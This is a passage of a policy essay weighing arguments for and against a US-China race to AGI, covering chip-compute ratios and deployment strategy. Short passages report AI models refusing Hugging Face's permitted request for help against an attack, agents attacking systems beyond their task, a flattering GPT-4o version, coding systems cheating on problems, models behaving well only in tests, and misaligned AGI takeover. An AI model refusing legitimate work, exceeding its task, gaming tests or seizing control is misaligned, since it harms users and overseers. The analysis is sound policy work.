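Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Dina (2026) notes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that a few weeks earlier he had said AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Huang suspects those who call for a slowdown of having ulterior motives. Nvidia also has an obvious motive to oppose a slowdown, because it sells chips to nearly everyone in the race.

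At the summit Huang listed predictions that he said had failed: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within 6 to 12 months, and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within 6 to 9 months. He also said people had thought GPT-2 and Llama 3, two older language models, were too dangerous to release.

The list is a good reason to distrust confident dates. But some of these forecasts were early rather than wrong, since models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei's May 2025 forecast about entry-level jobs, the best known on that subject, gave one to five years, so it has not yet failed. Most of the list also concerns jobs and coding rather than catastrophe. GPT-2 could not act as an agent, so its harmlessness is poor evidence about agents that break into other companies' systems. False alarms can justify lowering an estimate of the risk, but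 not to zero.

Sacks's post of August 2025 was more careful, saying that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Part of his case has held up, because several companies still share the frontier. But he also took comfort from models being "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that part has not held up. Within a year, OpenAI's agents were attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task.

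### Lives lost to delay

The Action Plan promises new drugs and medical breakthroughs. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the moral case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths. But because about 8 billion people are alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who agrees with Huang that the chance is zero will see no benefit in the delay, but someone who puts it at even 1% will accept the delay if it removes more than about a twenty-fifth of the risk.

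The calculation also assumes that a six-month delay at the frontier delays every benefit by six months. But according to the White House's Action Plan, the bottleneck is often the slow adoption of AI, especially in healthcare, rather than the availability of models. Pacing would leave hospitals and drug companies free to use the models they already have.

### Kreps's argument for a short transition

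Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, gives a different reason to hurry. She thinks the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are.

Kreps's argument starts from the security dilemma, a theory that the political scientist Robert Jervis developed. When a state cannot tell whether its rival's new capability is for attack or defence, it assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the rival. Striking early can then seem safer than waiting. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because satellites can count missiles but can't show what a model can do. A faster transition to AGI would shorten this period of uncertainty. AGI could then help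 keep the peace by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or where sanctions would lead, so that governments misjudge each other less often.

Kreps makes two important assumptions. One is that governments can see roughly how far others have got from published evaluations, the size of training runs and similar signs. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A race makes hiding more attractive, so the speed she wants could leave governments unable to judge each other's progress.

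She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On that timeline, cutting two decades of suspicion to one would be a large gain. But if AGI arrives by 2031, the ambiguous period is already short, and hurrying would mostly take time from the people trying to set up shared protocols. Her historical example also fits her argument poorly. The crises continued for years after both superpowers had the bomb, so the technology's arrival did not end the uncertainty.

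Kreps concludes that moving "quickly but thoughtfully" might be safer than a long delay, and that countries should treat AGI as shared infrastructure. This gives little support to a race for what Trump, in the Action Plan's epigraph, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

### The safety measures this camp accepts

The Action Plan contains more safety work than its title suggests. It concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems and on making them robust against attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other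 measures would prepare the government to respond to AI incidents.

One proposal is a binding requirement that institutions receiving federal research money buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wants this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises, but the burden would fall on biology laboratories, not AI developers.

The camp prefers that developers act responsibly by choice rather than under compulsion. Sacks accepts "targeted" measures against specific risks, Huang accepts testing before release, and the White House Accord of September 2026 relies on companies to police themselves, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Most of these measures would produce better information about dangerous models, but none sets a level of risk above which a company must stop. A developer could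 therefore learn that its model was dangerous and still be free to continue.

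## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics of the race think no country can safely win it. They mostly accept that AGI could arrive soon and make its owner very powerful, but they see this as a reason for the United States not to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the most systematic version. In their definition, a country races when its main aim in frontier AI is to get to AGI before anyone else. It avoids anything that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. They trace this policy to four assumptions:

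- AGI is feasible soon.
- A country that alone controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- Every other country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing already or probably will.

The argument that racing defeats its own purpose has three parts: racing greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, winning may not bring domination, and cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits expected from racing at much lower risk. The argument relies only on national self-interest, so it should persuade even an official who cares about nobody outside the United States.

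### Why solving alignment would not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five possible catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Misaligned AGI could take over. A small group could use obedient AGI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A series of disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapse. People could also gradually hand over decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors, until they no longer controlled much. Alignment by itself prevents only the takeover by misaligned AGI.

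Faster alignment research may not make up for the other dangers of a race, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each of five catastrophes has an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one is about 14%. If racing doubles each risk, that rises to about 27%. Even if racing also led to a complete solution to alignment, the chance of at least one of the other four would be about 22%. Real risks are not independent, however, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI which obeys its users may be easier to misuse.

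Many of the remedies are political. Congress has to pass laws, and China and the United States have to agree on terms that give the loser of the race no reason to start a war. Neither process would become ten times faster just because AI development did.

Racing can also hurt technical safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a developer that won't stop when the results are bad. AI systems that do alignment research could make up for the lost time, but racing developers have a strong incentive to use them to build more capable models instead.

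### Cutting corners

Brundage's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives some evidence that competition already makes developers less careful. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that companies had become better at testing, but thinks that if that were why they released models sooner, they would have fixed more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely used coding systems cheated on programming problems.

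Anthropic's paper on 2028 lacked evidence of this kind. But Brundage attributes the haste to competition between mostly American companies, so this evidence doesn't show that testing got worse because China was catching up. Companies also sometimes resist competitive pressure, as OpenAI did when it cancelled a release in 2026.

Brundage thinks competition has many benefits and does not want to end it. He wants common safety and security standards, ways to check that companies and countries follow them, and penalties for those that don't.

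### War before anyone wins

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two beliefs that motivate a race to build superintelligence also make racing irrational. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, including the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

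If China's leaders believe these things too, an American project close to success threatens their country's survival. They would have a reason to attack while they still could, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories to try to keep the war limited. They could also keep pace by stealing the technology. Better American security would make theft harder, which could make an attack more tempting.

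Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- **China does not understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The United States hides its progress.** This is unlikely to work, because a project of this size needs enormous data centres and a great deal of power.
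- **China thinks it can still win.** This requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety.

This is a serious problem for the view that a lead makes safety possible. A two-year lead gives American researchers time to work on alignment, but it also gives the Chinese government two years in which it expects to lose and can still try to prevent it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country in an AI race risks being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. The paper overlaps heavily with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier ones, so it is not independent support for them, but it is more careful about war. They acknowledge that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research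 that looks harmless. They argue that the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to avoid permanent inferiority.

Rendall and colleagues also think war could start by mistake. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both countries could enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated that decision. Brundage adds the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

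If Fearon is right that AGI could not defeat a nuclear deterrent, China would have much less reason to attack, but the United States would also have much less reason to race. Still, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that a country could attack first out of fear of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

### A race that both sides could lose

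A superintelligence that could overwhelm any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the superintelligence. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either reaches the finish. He considers the AGI race a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) also used the term for the AGI Manhattan Project that the US-China commission had proposed.

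Tegmark also has a good answer to companies that say they have a plan for controlling AGI but can't reveal it to competitors. A company that might lose the race should want the winner to know how to control its AGI, so it has a strong reason to publish the plan.

Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" instead, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Regulators would hold back AGI until its developers could show, with numbers, that it was safe enough. He compares this to the approval of jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour. Each country would adopt such rules for its own protection, as it does for drugs and aircraft. But because Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, the difficult part is still finding out which systems qualify, since an AI agent may behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

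The word "suicide" also fits only if disaster is almost certain. If the chance of losing control is 10%, the winner will probably survive, and an official who thinks Chinese domination would be almost as bad as extinction might accept the gamble. Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the problem in time if companies keep scaling quickly, but he gives no probability. Rendall and colleagues make the more modest claim that the disaster would be so bad that ignoring the risk is foolish, even if it will probably never happen.

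### Power concentrated at home

Katzke and Futerman think that winning the race could destroy democracy, which Americans who want to win often say they are defending. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat America's too, so the few people who controlled it would be more powerful than any institution in the country. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with that much power, or how courts could enforce their rulings against it.

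Today a president or general who wants to seize power needs the help of many soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. Perfectly obedient AI would remove that obstacle. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional or moral principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. A project that worked quickly and in secret would probably choose those principles without public input.

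The danger is greatest with a single national project like the one the commission proposed. It is smaller while several leading companies have similar AI, because any company that tried to seize power would face the others. A Chinese victory would certainly put the most powerful AI under an authoritarian government, whereas an American victory would only risk something similar. So even if the argument is right and an American victory is less valuable, many people would still prefer it to a Chinese one.

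### Whether the winner would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. They picture AI progress as a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no such power over one at level 29. The winner would therefore need a large lead, which rivals can prevent by stealing or distilling its models or sabotaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at about two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level means being able to withstand the most determined attacks by capable states. Military power also depends on manufacturing weapons in large numbers.

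An intelligence explosion could quickly put one country far ahead, but if that country lost control of its AI in the process, no country would dominate.

This part of the argument partly undermines the warnings about catastrophe. If AGI gives nobody a decisive advantage, a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent it, and a dictator can do less with it. The two parts work better as alternatives, where either the prize is enormous and the race is very dangerous, or the race is less dangerous but the prize is too small to justify large risks.

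Better weapons and more customers would help the United States even if they left it far short of world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to exclude competition for such benefits, so they leave much of Sacks's case for a large American AI industry unanswered.

### Deterrence and cooperation

One alternative to racing is a deterrence plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, starting with covert action or cyberattacks and using missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but not permanently. As algorithms improve, developers will eventually need less compute, and they could spread the work over many smaller sites that are harder to find. If data centres became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles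 would be the only option left, and using them could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether countries should try the plan.

They are much more confident about cooperation. Countries could agree on safety tests or limits to AI development, check that everyone complied and punish violations, perhaps with economic sanctions. They think each country would be willing to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But they admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, and they do not estimate how likely an agreement is. They make a good case that the United States and China should want an agreement, but their case that the two countries will reach one is much weaker.

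### If the leader slows down

These arguments apply fully to a country that races as fast as it can, but less to Amodei's plan for pacing, which accepts limits on American developers while still using chip controls to slow China. If the leader takes its time, it has less reason to cut corners, researchers can study each generation of models for longer, and Congress has more time to decide who should control the most powerful ones.

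Pausing to work on alignment does not reduce the danger of war in the same way. A project that stops for six months still produces an American superintelligence, and the delay gives China more time to attack the project. The outcome would be less threatening to Beijing only if the United States made a credible promise about how it would use its advantage, or gave China a share of the benefits.

Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's plan to use a "healthy lead" to work on safety. They write that he seems to assume that China would not start a war first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the US government would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They doubt this, because the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI and shown little concern about alignment. The claim about alignment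 is a little unfair, since the administration's AI Action Plan proposes research on controlling AI.

### If AGI arrives gradually

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a sudden jump in military power. They accept that if AI improves gradually, other countries can probably keep up and the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. The risks of war and of a takeover by whoever controls the AI would then be smaller, and developers would have more time to learn how to control it. The United States would also lose less by coming second.

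The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Amodei says progress has sped up drastically since the summer, which makes a sudden jump more plausible, but several companies still share the frontier. Brundage's warning about corner-cutting holds up best in either case, because companies can rush a model out to win customers whether or not it will ever give anyone military dominance.

### If China races anyway

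The best reply from people who favour a lead is that declining to race does not stop a rival. Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that considers superintelligence inevitable and therefore wants its own side to build it. If American companies stopped, Moonshot and DeepSeek would still want better models to sell, even if the Chinese government had no plan to win a race. They could reach the American level within months and then pass it. Most Chinese developers have also published less about safety than American ones. The United States would give up its lead and much of its bargaining power, and the world would face the same dangers from less careful companies.

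An example from Katzke and Futerman's own paper supports this reply. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. By these estimates, going ahead carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so a government that cares only about survival goes ahead.

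An agreement could reverse this result by reducing the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. Holding back would also be safer if there were more than about an 11% chance that an American project that kept control of its AI would still lead to an equally bad war or coup. But if China is certain to build superintelligence, the example favours going ahead unless doing so is almost certain to end in disaster. That conclusion depends on treating Chinese domination as no better than human extinction. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the original Manhattan Project, took the opposite view when he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

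The critics do not have a complete answer to the possibility that China will race regardless. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, concedes that cooperation would be foolish in that case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. That is some evidence about the government's intentions, but Chinese companies that are only competing for customers could still catch up.

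The reply is a convincing argument against a unilateral halt, but it does not show that the United States must go as fast as it can. A country several months ahead can slow down somewhat without falling behind.

Some precautions would also help regardless of what China does. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share what it learns about alignment, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods could be harder, because some of them also make models more useful and would help China catch up.

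*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or limit its pace. This could reduce the harm from falling behind China, but it would probably offer much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

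## The view that deployment matters more than the frontier

Some analysts think that a country gains from AI mainly by using it in factories, offices, hospitals and armed forces, and that the contest has no end point. In their view, a country with slightly worse models could still gain more than its rivals by using them more widely. Others mostly agree that the goal is to have the most capable model, whether they want to race, pace development or stop racing.

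JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the best models bring an unassailable advantage, and China as betting on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) granted that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI, but argued that China is competing instead to make models cheaper to run, to get people to use them and to put them into machines.

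### How a model becomes output or military power

A model adds to a country's output only when people use it to do work. Suppose one country's model saves a fifth of working time at firms that use it, but only a tenth of firms do. The country saves about 2% of its working time. If another country's model saves only a tenth of working time but half of the country's firms use it, the country saves about 5%. To reach half of its firms, a country needs workers who know how to use the model, software that connects it to their machines, and enough chips and electricity to run it all day.

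Turning AI into military power takes even more work. Bauschard points out that however high a model's benchmark score, someone still has to design the drones, get the minerals, make the parts, power the factories, train the engineers and move the finished drones to where the fighting is. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that the country that most quickly integrates new technology into war-fighting wins, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang takes the frontier seriously too, as he co-wrote the plan to deter rivals from building superintelligence.

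### Rhodium's comparison of eight layers

The most detailed comparison of these inputs is in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues for the research firm Rhodium Group. The report divides the technology into eight layers, converts market shares in each into a score from 0 to 4, and groups the United States with allies that include the other G7 countries, the EU, South Korea and Taiwan.

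| Layer | United States | Allies | China | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | China, by far |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | China |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | US and allies, by far |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | US and allies, by far |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | Level |
| Connectivity (such as mobile networks) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | US and allies, slightly |
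| Connected devices (such as phones and robots) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | China, by far |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | US and allies, by far |

Without its allies, the United States clearly beats China only in cloud infrastructure and applications. Goujon and colleagues conclude that it cannot match China's scale alone.

They estimate that by 2030 China will have enough electricity to run 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the American figure. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so with Chinese chips the same electricity would support the equivalent of only about 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match the United States, so chips limit China more than power does.

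The United States is weakest in materials. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical minerals. A rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to develop, so one planned now would probably open after 2031, too late for the medium term. Morgan Stanley, cited by Goujon and colleagues, estimates that replacing the Chinese parts in Tesla's second-generation humanoid robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

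The scores measure current market shares, not how much each layer matters. China's high score for models partly reflects popularity. In 2025, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, compared with 31% for American models. But every model that advanced the frontier since 2023 was American. The United States is also better at deployment than the two-bets description suggests. In June 2026 the ChatGPT app had almost 995 million monthly users, about three times as many as ByteDance's Doubao, and no Chinese company earned $1 billion a year from online business software. China's advantage is mainly in putting AI into physical things.

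### Two futures for 2035

Rhodium Group also imagines two outcomes for 2035, which it presents as a choice rather than a prediction.

In "Winning", the United States and its allies keep untrusted suppliers out of their critical networks because they fear cyberattacks. They pool their demand into a market large enough to compete with China's, which makes it worthwhile to build mines and factories outside China. They also agree on a tariff that takes effect automatically if China cuts off critical supplies. China depends on exports because its own consumers cannot buy everything it makes, so it eventually negotiates, including on AI safety.

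In "Game Over", Washington keeps assuming that the best models will win the contest and that allies will accept American control in return for access. Instead, allies build their own national systems, which are too small to be efficient, and fill the gaps with Chinese parts. China sells cheap robots, vehicles and 6G networks to much of the world, and the data from these machines improves its AI. China also uses its minerals to force concessions on export controls, and by 2035 it can make its own advanced chipmaking machines.

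Neither outcome depends on who builds AGI first. This makes the scenarios useful for thinking about the next few years of trade policy, but of little help in understanding what happens if AI progress becomes explosive.

### AI+ and following fast

China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the "AI+" policy in August 2025. The name refers to combining AI with fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. The policy aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by around the end of the decade. More than 30 national pilot bases test AI for particular industries and turn what works into standards, so other firms can adopt AI more cheaply.

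Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports an official figure, from 1 December, of more than 80% AI penetration in key industries. It does not define penetration, so a factory with one AI camera might count as much as a factory that AI mostly runs. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, suggests output per worker in each industry as a better test. It also doubts that rigid state-owned enterprises will adopt AI easily. The evidence from robots is more solid. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that China accounted for more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

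AI+ fits a "fast follow" strategy, in which a company lets its competitors pay for expensive discoveries, reproduces them some months later and competes on price. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can also rely on American work on alignment and security. They could do so only if American companies shared their methods and the methods suited Chinese models.

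Chinese developers may also be following the frontier out of necessity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that Chinese developers lacked the compute to train models as large as the biggest American ones. If they get enough chips, they may no longer be content to follow.

The same shortage limits deployment. Millions of AI agents working all day need large data centres, so the American advantage in compute helps the United States use AI as well as build it. China's open-weight models spread easily because anyone can download them, but they earn their developers little and customers can quickly switch to another model. Goujon and colleagues therefore expect Beijing to push Chinese devices, networks and data centres, which are harder to replace. Beijing may also share its models less freely. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public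 reports that it was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese scholar Gong Ke points out that the AI+ document never mentions AGI, but adds that the government understands its importance. An article in The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, reports that most influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent.

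Another article in The Wire China says it is a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China isn't serious about AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the government sees AGI and AI+ as reinforcing each other. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, does tell the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI. But this is far from a Manhattan Project, since the plan lists it alongside robots, agents and models for particular industries.

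The companies are much clearer. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say that AGI is their goal. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), recommitted the company to AGI in July and has since called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning of its risks. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suspects that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

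Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese researchers also tend to expect human-level intelligence to need interaction with the physical world, and so to arrive more slowly than in a software-driven explosion. If they are right, China's robots could help it reach AGI, and it would have less need to choose between deployment and the frontier.

Official language has changed as well. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. It did not call for a slowdown. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the government's own safety framework also warns that AI may accelerate itself. Leaders who take this seriously could decide to prevent such an explosion or to make sure China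 has one first.

Leading Chinese companies are therefore trying to build AGI, while the government seems to want to build an economy that runs on AI and keep AGI as an option. This weakens the claim that the United States is racing a Chinese national project, but it does not show that deployment matters more than the frontier, because Beijing could be wrong about what will decide the contest.

### What this would mean for safety

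If deployment decides the contest, slowing frontier research would weaken the United States less than the race framing implies. A six-month delay to the next generation of models would hardly affect a manufacturer that needs three years to rebuild its plants around the models it already has. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead in models without losing much economic or military power.

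It could also make an agreement easier, because each country would give up something less valuable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that the race narrative has made cooperation with China unacceptable to many people in the American AI industry and government, even though Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned.

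But if deployment matters more, some other safety measures would do more harm to the American position. Anthropic had to suspend models in June 2026, including Fable 5, which had been public for only days. Rhodium Group thinks the suspension pushed companies and governments towards Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once they have been downloaded. Hugging Face also turned to a Chinese model when OpenAI's models attacked it. It first asked commercial models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers to contain the attack. On the deployment view, a slower, predictable schedule for new models does little harm, while sudden withdrawals and overcautious refusals lose customers who may not come back.

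Deployment has dangers that slower frontier research would not remove. A country afraid of adopting AI too slowly could connect badly tested systems to its power grid or weapons, and every connected machine gives hackers another target.

### If a short lead became decisive

The main objection to this view is that AI might recursively improve itself. If that makes research fast enough, even a lead of a few months covers a great deal of progress. The leader's AI might then design better robots and substitutes for scarce minerals, which would reduce China's physical advantages too. Goujon and colleagues accept that recursive self-improvement could make the American compute advantage more important and raise the stakes at the frontier.

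Physical limits would slow the leader down. An AI could design a power plant in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to build it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that nuclear security experts tend to share Fearon's doubts about defeating a nuclear deterrent.

These replies are weakest where software can do damage by itself. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software at scale, without any new factories or minerals. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, described the result as "one-way transparency", because the United States could see China's vulnerabilities while China could not see America's. Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvement rather than specific training, and Goujon and colleagues think the same could happen in biology, chemistry and materials science. Wide deployment could become a weakness,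 because a country that runs its factories and grid on connected AI gives such a model more to attack.

Still, Goujon and colleagues expected China to have a similar model within months. Such a short lead is decisive only if the leader is willing to use it immediately or if AI progress becomes explosive. The deployment view is therefore persuasive about economic output and weapons production while several countries stay near the frontier, but much less persuasive about cyberattacks or a world in which AI does most AI research.

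### What would favour each side

The deployment view would gain support if output per worker grew fastest in the countries that used AI most widely, including those with second-best models. It would also gain support if the period when only American companies had a model like Mythos gave the United States no lasting military or economic advantage.

The case that the frontier matters more would be stronger if the American lead grew as AI took over more of the research, or if Chinese developers needed more than a year to match a new ability. Evidence that AI could cut the time needed to build mines, factories and power plants from years to months would strengthen it even more, because those delays protect a country that is behind on models.

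Some of this evidence will arrive later than the rest. Productivity statistics take years to show a clear trend, and an intelligence explosion could be over before they do.

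## How large the American advantage in computing power is

The United States probably has between six and nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack put the ratio at about 9 to 1 in October 2026. Two weeks later, the writer Dan Wang put it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of projections from 2 December, starts from about 6 to 1.

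Older estimates range more widely. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gave the United States 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, or 5 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77% and 12%, slightly more than 6 to 1. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claimed the American advantage was 10 to 1 and rising.

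### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimate of the American advantage, about 3 to 1, comes from counting chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025. This count treats Huawei and Nvidia chips as equal, but Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The count probably also includes too many Huawei chips. It assumes 1.9 million over 2024 and 2025, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes 800,000 in 2025 as double the highest public estimate.

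CSIS also left out smuggled chips because they are hard to count. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be a third of China's compute. If the true American advantage were 6 to 1, leaving those chips out would make it appear to be 9 to 1. A ratio of 7 to 1 that assumes the median would rise to nearly 9 to 1 at the low end of the smuggling estimate and fall below 5 to 1 at the high end.

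Estimates also differ because of offshore data centres. Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese company rents counts towards China's total. A comparison of the chips inside each country would exclude it.

The American lead is far larger in yearly additions than in total stock. Feith cites estimates that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's. It counts chips that American companies design, though factories in Taiwan make almost all of them. China's stock is much larger than Huawei's output alone would make it, because Chinese companies have bought, smuggled and rented American chips. The American advantage therefore depends heavily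 on how much of this access Washington allows and how much it can prevent.

The American advantage also depends on money. AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. Together, lower spending and higher prices would give Chinese companies less than a sixth as much new compute as American ones. Without the controls, the same spending would have bought a quarter as much. The difference in budgets remains large. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

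### How compute becomes time

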